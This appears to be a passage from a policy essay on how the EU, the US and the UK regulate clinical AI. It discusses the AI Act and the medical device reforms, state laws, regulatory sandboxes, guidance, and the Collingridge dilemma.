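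This is a good argument against making companies prepare the same documents twice. It is weaker against the AI Act as written, because a notified body will check the Act's requirements during its ordinary assessment of the device. It also does not show that device law covers the same risks. Li and colleagues found that the Medical Device Regulation concentrates on physical harm and addresses much less fully the harm that appears only across a population, such as bias from unrepresentative training data. A maker could show that its cancer software is accurate overall without finding out that it misses more cancers in one ethnic group.

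A single assessment that keeps the AI Act's additional questions would probably be the best solution. Whether companies get one depends on the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the Medical Device Regulation. Taylor Wessing expects lawmakers to decide how the two laws fit together mainly through this revision.

Trevino explained in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the proposal would also relax the classification of some devices, end fixed five-year recertification and make notified bodies' timetables more predictable. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the proposal had no impact assessment because it would not change the key features of existing law. That reasoning is hard to accept for software that would move from class IIa to class I, since its maker would no longer need an outside body to assess it.

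The Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026. It kept most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German inspection organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money by assessing devices, but it is right that the proposal would reduce independent checks.

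The full Parliament aims to vote early in 2027 and must then agree on a text with the Council. A company designing a mammogram reader today has a fixed date for its AI Act duties but does not know which of them will still apply. An expert interviewed by Medical Device Network expected a "disorderly transition" before companies benefit from a single system.

### Federal loosening and state laws in the United States

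In the United States, federal agencies have been removing rules while states add them. Healthcare Dive reported that in January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke AI policies that hinder innovation. The FDA has since relaxed its policy on decision support software, and the health department has repealed its disclosure rules for predictive tools. Landi (2026), in *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions*, reported that clinical AI had become a top strategic priority for the agency that runs Medicare.

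States have written laws on notices to patients, insurers' refusals of care and AI therapy. Some have also written laws that reach beyond health care, such as the broad Colorado law on AI risks that HIT Consultant described. Colorado passed it in 2024 and then postponed it, much as the EU did with its own AI law.

States cannot fully replace the FDA because federal law limits their power to add safety requirements for medical devices. But they license health professionals and protect consumers, so they tend to regulate how clinics and companies use AI rather than what a maker must prove before selling it. For example, a state can require a clinic to tell a patient that AI wrote a message, but this does not help the clinic find out how often the messages are wrong.

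Differences between state laws also make more work for organizations that use AI. The AAMC, which represents US medical schools and teaching hospitals, named an "unclear patchwork" of state rules among the obstacles to using AI. A therapy company that serves patients across the country has to keep its chatbot from treating people in Illinois and make it identify itself as AI in Utah. These differences matter less to a hospital with a single site. Having different laws also lets researchers compare states that have a rule with states that don't, which a single national law would prevent.

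Attempts to override state AI laws have so far mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. The order also called for national legislation, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law to override the state laws.

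The effect of any such law on medicine would depend heavily on its wording. California's requirement that a licensed professional make certain decisions to refuse care could count as an AI law or as an ordinary rule about medical practice. If Congress overrode the state rules without replacing them, patients could lose protections that no federal agency provides.

Professional bodies are filling some of the gap. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that industry groups had been writing guidance on AI agents because there was no federal regulation. Hospitals can adopt such guidance immediately, but they don't have to follow it.

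### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a regulator learn from a supervised trial before setting general policy. The MHRA opened one, AI Airlock, in 2024. Companies bring products that fit existing rules badly, and the regulator works through the problem with them, sometimes in simulations. Taking part does not authorise a company to sell its product.

One of the clearest results from the AI Airlock sandbox, which came from testing with TORTUS, concerns how a maker's description of a note-taking tool affects its legal status. This work probably helped the MHRA make the examples in its July 2026 guidance more practical, though it may not have been the only influence. Doctors and patient advocates still criticised the guidance, so early work with a company did not settle how much checking to leave to clinicians. The results do not show whether AI Airlock has brought products to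 patients sooner or made them safer.

The Utah prescription pilot is a more ambitious sandbox because the state agreed not to enforce some of its rules while real patients used the system. It can produce evidence about patients that a simulation cannot, but it also exposes them to more risk. UC Health (2026), the University of California's health system, cited Utah when it urged the federal government to consider sandboxes. UC Health argued that innovation stalls when the rules are uncertain, and that a sandbox lets hospitals test new uses of AI with monitoring and auditing until permanent rules exist.

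A sandbox gives a regulator knowledge early enough to shape the rules. But that knowledge comes from a few volunteers, who are probably better prepared than the average company. The regulator's staff may also become reluctant to reject a product they have spent a year helping to develop. Publishing the criteria for success and failure beforehand would reduce that risk.

Sandboxes can also be late. Cuatrecasas reported that EU countries now have until August 2027 to set up at least one each, a year later than the AI Act first required. But the Digital Omnibus lets makers of AI medical devices test them in real conditions outside a sandbox, subject to safeguards and existing rules on device studies.

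### Guidance, review clauses and a separate system for hospitals

Guidance is faster than a statute because a regulator can issue it without a legislative vote. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support took effect immediately. But this means policy can also change direction quickly. The FDA's 2022 guidance brought several tools for predicting sepsis and stroke under its oversight, according to Healthcare Dive. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, objected in AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* that this approach could keep useful tools out of patients' electronic records. The agency loosened the policy less than four years after issuing it. A company that takes five years to develop a product could face two different policies during development.

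ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's developing approach to products that keep changing favours companies that are already good at dealing with regulators and could concentrate the market. This is plausible, since a large company can pay people to write PCCPs and analyse monitoring data, while a start-up may have only one engineer to do both. This concern justifies helping small companies with the work, but not exempting them from rules that protect patients.

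A review clause requires lawmakers or officials to reconsider a law on a set date. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the Act's list of banned practices needs changing. Such a clause makes an outdated rule harder to forget, but a review changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. A sunset clause is stronger because the rule expires unless lawmakers renew it. Using one for patient protections would be dangerous, since a deadlocked legislature could end them by doing nothing.

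EU legislators can also let the Commission fill in or change details of a law through delegated acts. The Commission must use one to limit duplicate duties for devices. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, so the process can be much faster than passing a new law. But it involves less public debate, and a decision to drop a safety requirement that protected patients may look like a technical detail to others.

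Gottlieb has also proposed a separate system for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argued in JAMA Health Forum that Congress should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts told RAPS that they supported the plan, but that is too few to show how widely it is supported.

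There is a good case for treating such hospitals differently. A university hospital that builds a sepsis model for its own use has its patients' records and specialists who can investigate mistakes. Under separate rules, it could retrain the model when its patient population changes, without preparing an application designed for a company that sells to hundreds of hospitals.

But the hospital would also be judging its own product, and its researchers may want the model to succeed. The hardest problem would arise if the hospital shared the model with other sites, such as a small affiliated clinic, where the patients and equipment would be different, as they were when hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model. A sensible law would limit the special treatment to sites where the hospital had tested the model, and would require the hospital to publish the results. Even then, patients at academic centres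 would benefit first, while rural hospitals would still have to buy a commercial product.

### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the sociologist David Collingridge described the basic difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to decide which changes it needs. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

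Rules written early can miss later developments. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Waiting can quickly make restrictions more disruptive. In January 2024 the FDA could have restricted a service like OpenEvidence with almost no effect on medical practice, but doing so now would require hundreds of thousands of clinicians to change how they look things up.

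Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to reverse. For clinical AI, this favours clearances that expire and releasing products to more hospitals gradually. It also means a hospital should keep enough trained staff to manage without a product. This costs money, because a hospital that can switch off its AI mammogram reader at any time must keep paying radiologists who could do the extra work.

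Gary Marchant and other legal scholars call the wider difficulty of keeping the law up to date with technology the pacing problem. In a 2011 book, Marchant distinguished between laws that assume technology stays the same and institutions that have become slower at changing the law. PCCPs deal mainly with the first, because they let a product change under a fixed rule. They do little about slow institutions, since the FDA took five years and eight months to complete its guidance.

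Another legal scholar, Lyria Bennett Moses, argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that new technology can create a need for new rules, make it unclear how old ones apply, or leave old ones covering too much, covering too little, or serving no purpose. Faster rulemaking alone would not solve all of these problems. The FDA could clarify tomorrow when a chatbot that explains blood tests counts as a device, but the law might still cover too little.

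### Slow rules, flexible law or too few resources?

People who think the rules are too slow usually blame their design. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026) argues that device law is "heavily front-loaded" and relies too much on review before sale. Li and colleagues also considered the existing system inadequate for AI that keeps learning. In October 2026, American and British officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

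Others think existing law is mostly sufficient. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Institute, Coleman (2025) proposed relying on existing safety processes for most AI devices and adding special monitoring only where unpredictable output could cause meaningful harm. The early PCCPs support this view, because the FDA found a way to allow them before Congress acted. But Coleman's approach applies only to products the law already treats as devices.

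A third group thinks the main shortages are of evidence, staff and enforcement. In *Obermeyer Written Testimony* (2025), Obermeyer urged Congress to make more health data available and to focus regulation on what matters. Obermeyer co-founded a company that supplies such data and so has a financial interest in the first request. A 2025 report in JAMA recommended both wider FDA oversight and better tools for measuring whether AI works in clinics, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025). More oversight would require more staff, and the FDA lost the head of its digital health centre in January 2025.

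Attempts to set up testing outside government have also run into trouble. The Coalition for Health AI dropped its plan for a network of independent laboratories to test products. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* described concerns about companies' intellectual property and criticism from investors and some Trump officials. Opponents feared that Google, Microsoft and other large members would control which start-ups could enter the market. That is a fair objection to how the laboratories would be run, but hospitals still need someone to test the products.

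Each view predicts something that researchers could check.

| View | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Rules are too slow | A known harm continues until a new rule takes effect and then falls, while it continues in places without the rule |
| Existing law is flexible enough | Regulators and courts handle new kinds of product consistently under old rules, and safe products do not wait much longer than others |
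| Evidence, staff and enforcement are the real shortage | Results improve where regulators hire more staff or hospitals share data, even though the law stays the same |

The EU's experience fits the third view best. The AI Act became law in 2024, but the standards and authorities needed to apply it were not ready. Passing the Act sooner would have helped only if these had also been ready sooner. With general-purpose chatbots, the problem is the scope of the law. The FDA does not review them, so more reviewers would make little difference. But even a quickly passed rule for chatbots would need someone who could test whether they met it.

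Researchers may be able to tell these explanations apart once the AI Act's duties for devices begin in August 2028. All EU countries will share the same law, but some will have more inspectors and better medical records than others. Researchers could compare how often AI devices miss disease in each country before and after that date. They would need to start collecting results well beforehand and agree on which cancers count as missed, because countries screen women at different ages and intervals.
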